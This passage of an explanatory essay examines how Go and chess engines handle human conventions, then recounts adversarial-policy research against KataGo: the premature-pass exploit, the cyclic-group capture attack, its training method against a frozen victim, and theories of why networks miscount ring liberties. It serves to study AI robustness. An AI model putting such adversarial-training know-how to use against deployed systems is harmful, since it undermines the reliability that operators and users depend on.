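Engines can also play strangely when they are losing. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed in the fourth game against Lee Sedol once its chance of winning fell. It made threats that Lee could easily refute, some of which cost it points. Morandin and colleagues note that a chance of winning near zero is as poor a guide to choosing moves as one near 100%, because good and bad moves look almost the same.

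A person who is hopelessly behind usually resigns. The reward gives an engine no reason to resign, since resigning is a certain loss and playing on can't be worse. In KataGo's self-play, Wu had the engine finish every game, but search less once one side's chance of winning had stayed below 5% for five turns.

KataGo can resign against people because its developers gave it a rule for resigning. Under the sample settings file *gtp_example.cfg*, the engine resigns when it estimates its chance of winning at below 5% (−0.90 on a scale from −1 to +1) for three turns in a row. By default it may resign even if it is only slightly behind on points, but a separate setting prevents this.

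Draws in chess raise a similar issue. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forced a draw with a pawn move. A grandmaster who studied the position said practically nobody would play that move. Other moves also drew without risk to Black and gave White a chance to go wrong.

AlphaZero's training explains the choice. Every drawing move has an expected result of zero against perfect replies. If a human opponent would blunder and lose one time in five after a trickier move, that move is worth 0.2. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and an opponent that strong would seldom make that mistake.

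Japanese Go has special rulings that settle a group's status in some positions without further play. One such position is the bent four in the corner, where the attacker can start a ko fight over a surrounded group at any time but the group's owner can't. Japanese rules declare the group dead. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the attacker has to capture it, and the owner may be able to save it by making threats elsewhere that the attacker must answer. An engine trained only under Tromp–Taylor rules would have no reason to treat such a group as dead.

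KataGo's territory rules reproduce this ruling by changing how ko works in the clean-up phases, so that threats elsewhere no longer help. They don't reproduce every ruling. In a position called "three points without capturing", KataGo's rules usually give the player three points, as the traditional Japanese ruling did. Under the modern rules, the position is a seki, and the player has to settle for two points to get anything. An engine could therefore disagree with today's players and agree with their predecessors, without any difference in how well it reads the board.

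### Two uses of the argument

People use this argument to defend engines, and also to question what their strength proves.

On this argument, we shouldn't blame an engine for playing badly under rules it wasn't trained on. In the forum thread *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, one commenter explains that KataGo basically uses Tromp–Taylor rules, under which passing before capturing dead stones can be a fatal mistake. The commenter calls the engine's behaviour more of a "mismatch" than a bug.

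The defence works only if the two rulesets give different results in the position, and if the engine's move was reasonable under the rules it trained under. The dispute over engines that pass too early is largely about whether these conditions hold. If an engine loses a huge group because it evaluated the group as safe, the defence fails, because the group comes off the board under either ruleset.

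The argument also gives a reason not to infer human-like understanding from strength. Imagine two engines that are equally strong under R, only one of which follows a convention that R ignores. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{follows the convention})}{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{ignores it})}=1$$

so learning that an engine is strong doesn't make it any more likely that the engine follows the convention. This is a narrow conclusion, because it doesn't show that the engine misunderstands the board.

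Anyone who excuses an engine's odd behaviour because it was playing a slightly different game should also accept that its wins are evidence of skill at that game. Most of the skill surely carries over, because the rulesets agree on nearly every position. According to the notes to KataGo's opening books, Tromp–Taylor and Chinese rules are the same for most practical purposes. But the engine's wins don't show that it would handle the positions where the rules differ as people do.

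### Where engines can get conventions

One reply to the argument is that designers can add the conventions. KataGo has a "friendly passing" option for this purpose. According to KataGo's release notes for version 1.8.1, it applies by default when the user selects a named ruleset other than Tromp–Taylor. If the opponent has just passed and no useful moves remain, KataGo will more often pass too, without first capturing many of the dead stones.

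Other settings make KataGo imitate human manners. The sample settings file halves KataGo's search after an opponent's pass and cuts it to a quarter after two passes, for "human-friendliness". KataGo also searches less when it is almost certain to win, so that people don't have to wait. A later version can delay its moves by a random amount, with shorter delays for obvious moves. According to KataGo's release notes, this should make its pace feel more natural.

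These options make an engine more pleasant to play against, but they fit the argument's conclusion because the engine's designers supplied the behaviour. For example, an engine that pauses before a difficult move because of a timer hasn't learned anything about courtesy. The options are therefore weak evidence about what the network understands.

Training on human games is a more serious challenge, because it removes the premise that the engine has never seen people play. It also changes the goal to predicting human moves, with a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the network gave to the move the person made. Suppose people pass in 95% of positions of some kind. A network that gives passing a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, and one that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.20. Training therefore pushes the network towards the human habit, even if passing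 makes no difference to who wins.

Maia, a chess engine based on the AlphaZero method, learned in this way. According to Maia Chess, its goal is to play the move a human would play, which is not necessarily the best one. Its developers made nine versions for players of different ratings, each trained on 12 million games. According to the developers, quoted in the Lichess forum thread *Maia public website*, the version for the weakest players correctly predicts more than half of their moves.

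KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a similar network for Go, released in July 2024, that predicts the moves of players of different ranks and historical periods. In an example from KataGo's release notes, it predicts that a near-beginner will follow the opponent's last move and that a top-ranked player will attack a precise weak point.

Engines can therefore learn human habits, including bad ones, but they can copy a habit without knowing what it is for. A record of moves also leaves out some conventions. It shows when players passed, but they usually agree on which stones are dead afterwards, so the training data for a network that predicts moves may not include that agreement.

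A language model can adopt the mannerisms of an expert. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents a model that explains Go moves in players' own terms. In one sample, it describes picking up a fan and waving it gently before discussing its options. The model often uses Go terms correctly but sometimes misapplies them, mostly in the opening.

The best reply to the argument is that people don't learn conventions from the rules either. Someone who learned Go from a page of rules and had only played one equally isolated friend might not know when to resign or how to settle a disagreement about dead stones. We wouldn't conclude that this person couldn't understand Go, only that they needed someone to tell them how other people play.

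This argument is a good reason not to treat ignorance of a convention as a failure of understanding. Many conventions exist because people care about things besides the result, such as their time and their opponent's feelings, and an engine's reward usually leaves these out. It is more useful to compare how people and engines handle a custom once someone has explained it. A person who hears that players don't make each other capture dead stones can apply this to a new position, and can see why it would be wrong to pass while it is still unclear whether a group is dead. KataGo's developers had to turn the same explanation into a setting and decide in advance when it should apply.

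## The premature-pass experiment and the dispute about its rules

When people play Go, it is good manners to pass while dead stones are still on the board, but under the rules that programs learn from, the same pass can lose the game. In November 2022 this difference started an argument about whether anyone had really beaten KataGo. The first version of a paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported an opponent that won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo's network playing without search. In nearly every win, KataGo passed too early, the opponent passed as well, and the game ended.

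Many Go players judged the final boards to be easy wins for KataGo. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the same team soon found an attack that doesn't depend on how the game is scored. But it is a rare case of an engine acting as people do when the rules it was playing under called for something else.

### Training an opponent for one engine

The method is a variation on self-play. A program called the adversary is trained only to beat one particular engine, the victim. It plays all its games against the victim, whose network stays frozen. When the adversary looks ahead, it takes the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network, so its search explores what this version of KataGo would do rather than what a good player would do. The adversary can use the network's outputs but has no access to its internals, and like any other player, it can only place stones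 or pass.

The adversary began by playing at random, which almost never beats KataGo, so it would have had few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an earlier, weaker KataGo network and moved it on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. According to the final version of the paper, training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used about 0.13% as much computation. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network playing without search.

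The adversary surrounds a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

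KataGo's network typically mispredicted the score by about 223 points, on a board with 361. The adversary's network, which had trained on games like these, was typically off by less than two points. So a neural network can learn to score such positions, though KataGo's had not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the positions were too different from those KataGo had seen in self-play.

Much cruder opponents could exploit the same weakness. One that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo's latest network played Black without search. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that chose its moves at random and passed only when that would win. None of these opponents did well once KataGo searched with four visits per move.

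### How Tromp–Taylor rules score the board

Tromp–Taylor rules score the board exactly as it stands after two passes. Players get a point for each of their stones and a point for each empty point that reaches only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. The scores are

$$S_B=|B|+|E_B| \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_W=|W|+|E_W|+k$$

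where $B$ and $W$ are the sets of black and white stones, $E_B$ and $E_W$ are the empty points that reach only Black or only White, and $k$ is the komi. Empty points that reach both colours count for neither player.

In a simplified position on a 9×9 board (81 points) with a komi of 7, Black has a corner worth 22 points, counting both stones and empty points. White has a connected wall of 12 stones around it. The rest of the board is 45 empty points and two black stones that both players agree are dead.

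| Scoring | Black | White before komi | White after komi | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The players remove the dead stones | 22 | 59 | 66 | White wins by 44 |
| Tromp–Taylor rules | 24 | 12 | 19 | Black wins by 5 |

If the players remove the two dead black stones, White gets 12 points for the wall and 47 for the area behind it. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, those two stones stay on the board and count for Black. All 45 empty points in the area then reach both a white stone and a black one, so neither player gets them, and White scores only the 12 points for the wall.

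White could have avoided this by capturing the two stones before passing. Each has at most four liberties, so White would need at most eight moves if Black did not try to save them. These moves would not lower White's score, because Tromp–Taylor rules use area scoring.

### Were the rules foreign to KataGo?

Critics mainly complained that the researchers had judged KataGo by rules that nobody uses. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a user of the Online Go Server wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". Another user pointed out that every ruleset on that server includes a phase for removing dead stones. In a Reddit thread that xutw21 started, several players made the same complaint, and one who gave their rank as 6-dan called the research an insult to the Go community.

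Some people went further and argued that KataGo deserved praise. It exists mainly to play against people and analyse their games, and most people would be annoyed by an engine that always captured every dead stone. On this view, KataGo had done what its users wanted instead of trying to win under a technical scoring rule.

Adam Gleave replied in the Reddit thread that his team had used KataGo's own scoring code unchanged. KataGo's network was trained under many rulesets and receives the current one as an input. KataGo would not have won the published games under any of the area-scoring rulesets used in its training.

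The final version of the paper adds that the ruleset used in the matches was at least as common in KataGo's training as any other. Wu estimated that it made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rulesets that differ only in ways that don't matter here. Even 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million training games would be more than a million games.

KataGo's "friendly passing" option, which makes it pass more readily against people, was off in these matches. When the researchers tried to copy the adversary's trick by hand, they succeeded only with this option on. The critics' explanation would have been a good one for those hand-played games.

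The argument then turned to KataGo's exception for pass-alive territory. In self-play, the program removes any opposing stones there before it counts the score. Some critics took this to mean that KataGo had never needed to capture dead stones in training, but that the researchers had tested it under rules that required this.

But pass-alive territory is much narrower than what players normally call territory. Under KataGo's published rules, an area qualifies only if every group bordering it is pass-alive and every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to one of those groups.

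In the 9×9 example, White's area meets neither condition. If White kept passing, Black could fill the open area until the wall had one liberty left and then capture it, so the wall isn't pass-alive. The wall also couldn't touch enough of the area, because a connected group of 12 stones can have at most 26 neighbouring points and the area has 47. The modification therefore removes nothing, and Black still wins by five points. The same thing happened in the adversary's games, because KataGo passed long before its territory was pass-alive.

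Kellin Pelrine, one of the critics in the Reddit thread, first suspected that the attack exploited the way KataGo's documentation described the rules, not the engine itself. After Gleave explained the definition of pass-alive, Pelrine wrote that there seemed to be "something more than just an exploit against the rules" and later became a co-author of the paper. Other critics also withdrew the claim after checking the definition.

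Pelrine had noticed that the adversary's corner wasn't pass-alive either. Gleave answered that it didn't need to be because it contained no white stones. If KataGo, playing White, had even one hopeless stone there, the corner's empty points would have counted for neither player and KataGo would have won by the komi.

A weaker version of the critics' explanation is still possible. KataGo also trained under territory scoring, where it is safe to pass with dead stones on the board because the clean-up phases come afterwards. The network may have learned to pass in such positions and then done the same under area scoring. But its input identifies the scoring system, so this would mean the network failed to use that information.

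### Rare positions and a little search

The best remaining objection is that such positions were very rare in KataGo's training. As one Reddit commenter pointed out, a player who is losing in self-play normally keeps playing until there is nowhere left to play. By then most of the dead stones are gone, so the training games contain few positions in which a pass would throw away a won game. Another commenter suggested that search widens this gap in training, because if the search finds that a trick fails against good replies, the engine never plays the trick and the network never learns to answer it.

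This explains the mistake well, but it was still a mistake. KataGo's code contains the right scoring rule, and its network had the chance to learn what the rule implies. The network learned this only well enough for the positions that self-play produces.

A small amount of search corrects the mistake because the refutation is only two moves deep. Suppose the network gives the position after KataGo's pass a value of 0.99. When the search tries a pass in reply, the game ends and KataGo loses under the rules, which scores −1. The average value of passing falls to (0.99 − 1)/2, or about zero, and a move that captures a dead stone looks far better. However, the search may not try that reply at once if the network gives it a low probability.

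The ordinary version of the adversary won only 15% of its games against KataGo at eight visits. It models KataGo as taking its moves straight from the policy network, which is wrong once KataGo searches. Another version, which needs more computation, runs a copy of KataGo's search every time it simulates one of KataGo's replies. This version won 88% of its games at eight visits but only 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

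The first version of the paper reported much better results against KataGo with search, with a win rate of over 99% at 32 visits and up to 54% at 64. Wu tried to reproduce these results, and in the published positions he could get the network alone to pass, but KataGo stopped passing with even a tiny amount of search. The figures in the final version are much closer to what he found.

They also mean that the pass-adversary never beat an engine of superhuman strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's latest network is rated about 2,738 without search, on a scale where the best human player was then rated 3,845. By Elo's formula, it would beat that player about once in 590 games. With eight visits, its estimated rating is 3,063, which would put it among the top 500 players in the world. Wang and colleagues estimate that superhuman play starts at around 128 visits.

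In the Reddit thread, Wu objected to the first version's description of KataGo with 64 visits as near-superhuman. He argued that AlphaZero's method produces superhuman play only in positions that resemble those from self-play, and that an engine needs more search in other positions. He added that engines typically use millions of visits per move in serious matches. Gleave replied that some programs on public Go servers play without search and still beat strong players. He also doubted that search would always be enough, since it usually can't reach the end of the game and has to rely on the value network.

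Gleave's doubt doesn't apply to the early pass, where the end of the game is two moves away. Wu was right that search is a good remedy for this weakness. The experiment is evidence about what the network had learned, but much weaker evidence about KataGo as people normally use it.

### A human habit without the human reason

The claim that KataGo lost only because the researchers used foreign rules is therefore wrong. The claim that it passed early to respect its users' wishes is also wrong. A learned preference for human custom should have persisted with a few more visits of search, but KataGo stopped passing early because the search found that passing lost the game.

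Even so, the network's prediction was close to what a human player would have predicted. FAR AI's *Pass attack*, the researchers' own page about these games, says KataGo's confidence is "in a way" right, because KataGo could easily have captured most of the adversary's stones. The network seems to have predicted correctly which stones would die if play continued, but it was wrong about what would happen if play stopped.

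The premature-pass experiment separates a Go player's understanding of which stones will survive from their understanding of how a pass turns the position into a result. The games give little reason to doubt KataGo's judgement of the stones. A beginner could learn the effect of a pass in a minute, but the network got it wrong with almost complete confidence. Its strength in ordinary games had not required it to learn the rule for ending a game in every kind of position where it applies.

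The early pass is not much evidence that the network understands the human convention either. An engine has no reason, from training alone, to adopt a convention that doesn't affect the result, and here following it lost the game. One Reddit commenter would also pass in these positions, but would resume play if the opponent disputed which stones were dead. KataGo passed with no agreement about the dead stones and no way to resume play.

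For a fair comparison with people, we would have to tell the human players beforehand that every stone left on the board counts as alive. Most would presumably capture the dead stones before passing. Some might still pass too early from habit if they had only a second for each move, which is closer to how a network plays without search. A few such mistakes wouldn't make us doubt that they understood the rule, especially if they corrected themselves when given time to think. KataGo also corrects itself with a little search, but the network alone makes the mistake almost every time.

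### A rule against early passing

To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code. The modified engine could pass only if it had no legal moves left, or if its only legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, where it might have filled in its own liberties until it lost the group. The adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games, even though KataGo's network had not changed.

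With the rule, the average game against the adversary grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a typical professional game, because KataGo kept playing long after the result was clear. A human opponent would find that tedious. The rule also depends on an algorithm that people wrote specifically for Go, so it doesn't show that a network could learn the same thing from its own games.

The ban on early passing also introduced a new mistake, because it applies even when passing is the right move, as it often is in the kind of standoff called seki. Wang and colleagues show a position in which ordinary KataGo, with 128 visits, passes and goes on to win by 8.5 points. The modified engine isn't allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25.5 points. One adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, although it lost to ordinary KataGo.

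Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the modified engine. This one learned to capture a huge group of KataGo's stones, which wins under any scoring rule. It succeeded even when KataGo searched thousands of positions for each move. According to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*, the new weakness has been much harder to defend against than the early pass.

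## The ring-shaped groups that Go engines misjudge

Once KataGo could no longer pass early, an adversary had to beat it on the board. Wang and colleagues then trained one that wins by capturing a large cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring.

### How the adversary learned the attack

As before, the adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, but this time against a longer series of them. Wang and colleagues began with an early network without search, moved on to later networks, and then kept increasing the search, up to 131,072 visits.

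Training took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo, which reduces the share to about 10%.

Before it targeted rings, the adversary lured KataGo into forming large groups of any shape with few liberties. After about 220 million training steps, this was beating KataGo playing without search. KataGo would fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and then lose them all. The attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, probably because the capture came so soon after the mistake that a search could find it.

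At around 270 million training steps, the adversary began to target rings most of the time. Near 500 million, it began to win consistently against KataGo with search, using rings that could no longer be saved several moves before the capture. Because it trained against longer and longer searches, the adversary tended to exploit a weakness that search is bad at correcting.

### A game against the adversary

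A Go expert on the team went through one typical game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

The adversary's first moves were poor, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones were dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere, the adversary played close to the edge, which let KataGo take control of the centre.

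From move 74, the adversary used the four stones as bait. KataGo's stones already surrounded them on several sides, and over the next hundred moves formed a connected ring around the bait. Meanwhile, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside.

Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won easily. The expert thought that any human of KataGo's usual strength would have found the saving moves at once, and that someone who had played for a few months might have too. The game went on for another 109 moves after move 189, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

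In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

### Win rates with more and more search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these matches against KataGo's latest network at the time.

| KataGo's search | Games | Won by the adversary |
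|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%. Even 58% would be remarkable, since KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The ban on early passing made little difference. With the ban, KataGo lost 95.7% of its games at 4,096 visits.

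More search helps. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. These positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits.

The final version set deeper traps. The last chance to save the ring came on average 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 of its wins against low-search KataGo, and 8.4 moves before in 25 wins against high-search KataGo. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

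A search that reached the capture would get the right answer, because the program's code removes captured stones correctly. But the policy network gives little probability to moves that would be pointless if the group were safe, and averaging can't cancel the value network's errors because they are in the same direction in almost every position leading to the capture.

### Amateurs, other engines and a human imitator

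The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and by 65.5 with the other. The team also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage against people because it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Even so, these games are useful evidence that ordinary players don't share KataGo's weakness, or at least not in a form this adversary can exploit.

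Other Go engines also misjudge ring-shaped groups. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), although it had never trained against either engine and was still predicting KataGo's replies. These win rates are lower than those against KataGo, but the best human players almost never beat these engines. Wu, KataGo's developer, entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a fourth engine, MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them badly. He suspects that an adversary trained against one of these engines would beat it consistently.

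Kellin Pelrine, the early critic who had joined the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without help from a program. He set up a small group for the engine to surround, then surrounded the engine's ring from outside while the engine completed it. He kept enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. According to the team's page *Human games*, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on KGS. In the fifteenth he captured the ring, but the program was still ahead on points.

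Pelrine won after giving that program nine handicap stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo had needed two in his own favour. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that other Go enthusiasts have since beaten the engines Sai and Fine Art in the same way.

These games show that the weakness doesn't depend on some exact arrangement of stones that only a computer could find, because a person can explain the method in a few sentences and carry it out at the board. In the forum discussion that Wu took part in, a commenter objected that the headline result was really one program using a great deal of computation to beat another. That is a fair description only of how the weakness was found.

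### A way of counting that fails on rings

Wu offered an explanation based on how KataGo's network processes the board. The network is convolutional, which means it works in layers, and each layer computes the values at a point from the previous layer's values at that point and the points right next to it. Information therefore travels across the board one step per layer, which Wu compared to a game of telephone.

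The number of liberties a group has depends on all its stones, which may stretch across the board. Wu suggests that the network learns to pass running totals along the group. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $N(i)$ be the stones of the same colour that touch it. The total passed from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\in N(i),\;k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

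and the count at stone $i$ is its own liberties plus everything its neighbours pass to it:

$$L_i=\ell_i+\sum_{k\in N(i)} m_{k\to i}$$

A working version of the method would also need to correct for empty points that touch two stones of the group. If the group branches like a tree, each liberty's count can reach a given stone by only one route, so the method counts that liberty once. In a ring, counts can arrive from both directions and keep circulating, so the method can count the same liberty more than once.

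The table gives the count at one stone in a group of 24 stones with eight liberties, one beside every third stone. The chosen stone has a liberty of its own. In one case the stones form an open line with this stone at the end, and in the other they form a ring.

| Steps | Open line | Closed ring | Correct number |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 12 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 24 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 36 | 8 | 25 | 8 |

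The count rises to eight and stops in the line, but in the ring it passes eight after 12 steps, when the liberty on the far side has been counted from both directions. KataGo's network at the time had 40 blocks of layers, most with two steps each, which was enough for totals to go around this ring about three times.

An inflated count matters because the ring and the stones inside it are in a race to capture each other. Suppose the ring has eight liberties, the inner group has five, they share none, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the inner group, which takes five moves. It can play elsewhere three times while the adversary fills the ring's liberties and still win the race. If it plays elsewhere a fourth time, the ring will have four liberties left and the adversary will win. If the ring's liberties were miscounted as 25, KataGo would seem to have 20 moves to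 spare.

Wu thinks the network never learned a better method because very few positions required one. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, but a few layers can span them. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in less than 0.1% of games, or at most about 57,000 of KataGo's training games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, taking up capacity the network could use for something else.

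Wu was more than 70% confident that this is the main reason for the weakness, even if some details are wrong. But according to his 2019 description of KataGo, the network's inputs mark every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, so it doesn't have to count in those cases. This needn't contradict the theory, because in the example the race is lost when the ring still has four liberties, before any such mark appears. Oddly, though, KataGo often stays confident until one move before the capture, when the correct count should have been among its inputs for some time. Either the network gives those inputs too little weight in such positions, or it is getting something else wrong as well.

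A few of the network's layers also compute averages and maximums over the whole board, so some information can travel directly between distant points. But these summaries probably wouldn't correct the liberty count, because they don't record which liberties belong to which group.

### What happens when the ring is broken

One commenter doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported the theory, because KataGo handles such problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters. In many of the misjudged positions, he could make KataGo's evaluation correct again by changing a few stones to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded.

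Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with tighter controls. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone in the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and left the liberty counts, the best moves and the fate of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently.

This is good evidence that the networks respond to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that they miscount liberties, because a ring also changes how eyes work. Normally an eye is false, and gives no lasting safety, if the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may be connected the long way round, which makes the eye real. A network that had learned something crude about rings and eyes might therefore fail the same comparison. The ring positions Wu later added to KataGo's training varied the number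 of liberties in some cases and the number of apparently false eyes in others, so he seems to have had both possibilities in mind.

Wang and colleagues then looked inside the network. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. When they compared a position containing a complete ring with a matching position where the ring was broken, two or three channels in layer 26 differed across the entire board. They found no comparable difference in earlier layers. The same channels stood out in three pairs of positions, though more faintly in the pair where the ring was safe. The effect disappeared in a fourth pair, where the ring was already broken and the altered stone made no difference to it.

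The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions, so they are probably connected with the weakness. But Wang and colleagues warn that the error may not start at layer 26, since the two networks begin to diverge clearly around layer 21. A difference that covers the whole board also looks more like a judgement about the position than a running total passed along one group. Confirming Wu's theory would require finding the totals and showing that changing them changes the evaluation.

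### Networks that can see the whole board at once

One way to test Wu's explanation is to try a network that doesn't pass information from neighbour to neighbour. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer can relate any part of the board to any other. Wu said beforehand that he had "no idea" whether a transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from self-play alone and estimated that it reached the level of top professionals. The transformer had the same weakness. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 search visits per move. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, also beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

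They also built a ring position on an 11×11 board that was winning for Black. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the ring position correctly too.

The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. This counts against part of Wu's explanation but not all of it, because a transformer could also learn to add up liberties in a way that double-counts them around a ring, if that method is easier to learn and almost always works. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an engine that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

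A different experiment makes self-play look less essential. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. (This is not the Wu who developed KataGo.) One network was purely convolutional, and the other used transformers for three of its ten blocks. Each played 720 games against the adversary from openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%.

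They also measured how well each network predicted the final owner of points on the board, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that answered zero everywhere, giving each player an even chance, would score 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong, and the mixed network did about as well as one that always answered zero.

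The design of a network seems to affect how serious the weakness is. But the convolutional network in this experiment misjudged rings even though it learned from human games, not self-play. The networks were small, and some of their losses may reflect weak play in general. Still, large rings were rare in the training games of all the affected networks, which fits the part of Wu's theory about scarce data better than the part about convolution.

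### A different concept or a rare mistake?

Someone who understands what a liberty is can count the liberties of a group of any shape, slowly if necessary. One reading of the evidence is that the engines learned only an approximation of this concept, not the concept itself, and that the approximation gives the right answer for almost every group that comes up in play.

On the other, more generous reading, KataGo has the concept but applies it badly in a rare and confusing case, as people do. Strong players also miscount liberties in long races, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of a liberty. More search often leads KataGo to the right move, much as a person might correct a mistake by looking again.

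The generous reading fits the whole program better than it fits the network alone, since the program's code contains the exact rules. Search corrects the network's error only by playing the position out, and the network will misjudge the next ring in the same way.

The pattern of errors also suggests a near-copy. Human miscounts should go in both directions and be more common when a group is long or the player is tired. When the engines err, they always overestimate the ring's safety. Separately trained engines make the same error, and changing one stone can remove it. This looks like the wrong method applied consistently. The position probably isn't confusing in the ordinary sense, since the same engines correctly judge groups that are just as large but don't close into a ring.

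Later adversaries used rings of other sizes, with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that people see these as the same trick, and that someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo networks that had learned to resist one version often lost to another. If training had corrected their concept of a liberty, that resistance should have carried over to the other versions.

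This conclusion applies more safely to groups in general than to liberties in particular, because the paired positions don't show whether the network miscounts liberties or misjudges eyes. Either way, its judgement of whether a group will survive depends on something that doesn't affect the group's survival. An amateur who understands Go far less well overall seems to understand this part of it better than the network does.

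### Do learners converge on natural concepts?

The weakness also started an argument about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. "Tree" might be one example. There are countless slightly different ways to separate trees from other things, but people and machines should settle on much the same one.

In the forum discussion, one commenter called KataGo's failure "a pretty big strike" against this idea. Go has very simple rules, and a liberty is one of its clearest concepts, so if there is any concept that every learner should arrive at, it is this one. Yet KataGo apparently learned something that matches it almost everywhere in normal play but differs enough for a much weaker player to exploit.

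One reply in that discussion described two simple concepts an engine could learn. The first is the set of empty points next to a group, and the second is the total you get by going from stone to stone and adding up the empty points beside each. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute because it doesn't require remembering which points have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a network of connections without recording where it has been, which works on trees but fails on loops. Ordinary games of Go hardly ever distinguish the two concepts, so a small difference in how easy they are to learn could decide which one an engine learns.

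This explains the failure, but accepting it means giving up much of the hypothesis. If which concept is easier depends on how the learner computes, a concept that is natural for a neural network may not be natural for a person. The critic had made a related point, that an abstraction isn't natural in any useful sense if it is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it.

Another commenter thought the hypothesis was weakened but not refuted, since KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and training it to resist adversaries would probably bring it closer. That prediction is reasonable and testable. It also narrows the claim from any capable learner to learners whose training includes people or programs looking for their mistakes.

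KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, MiniGo and the transformer all misjudge ring-shaped groups, though different teams trained them and the transformer is a different kind of network. If they share a concept, it differs from the one people use. Their shared error is not independent evidence, however, because all five learned by nearly the same method from games in which large rings almost never mattered.

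## Attempts to train the weakness away

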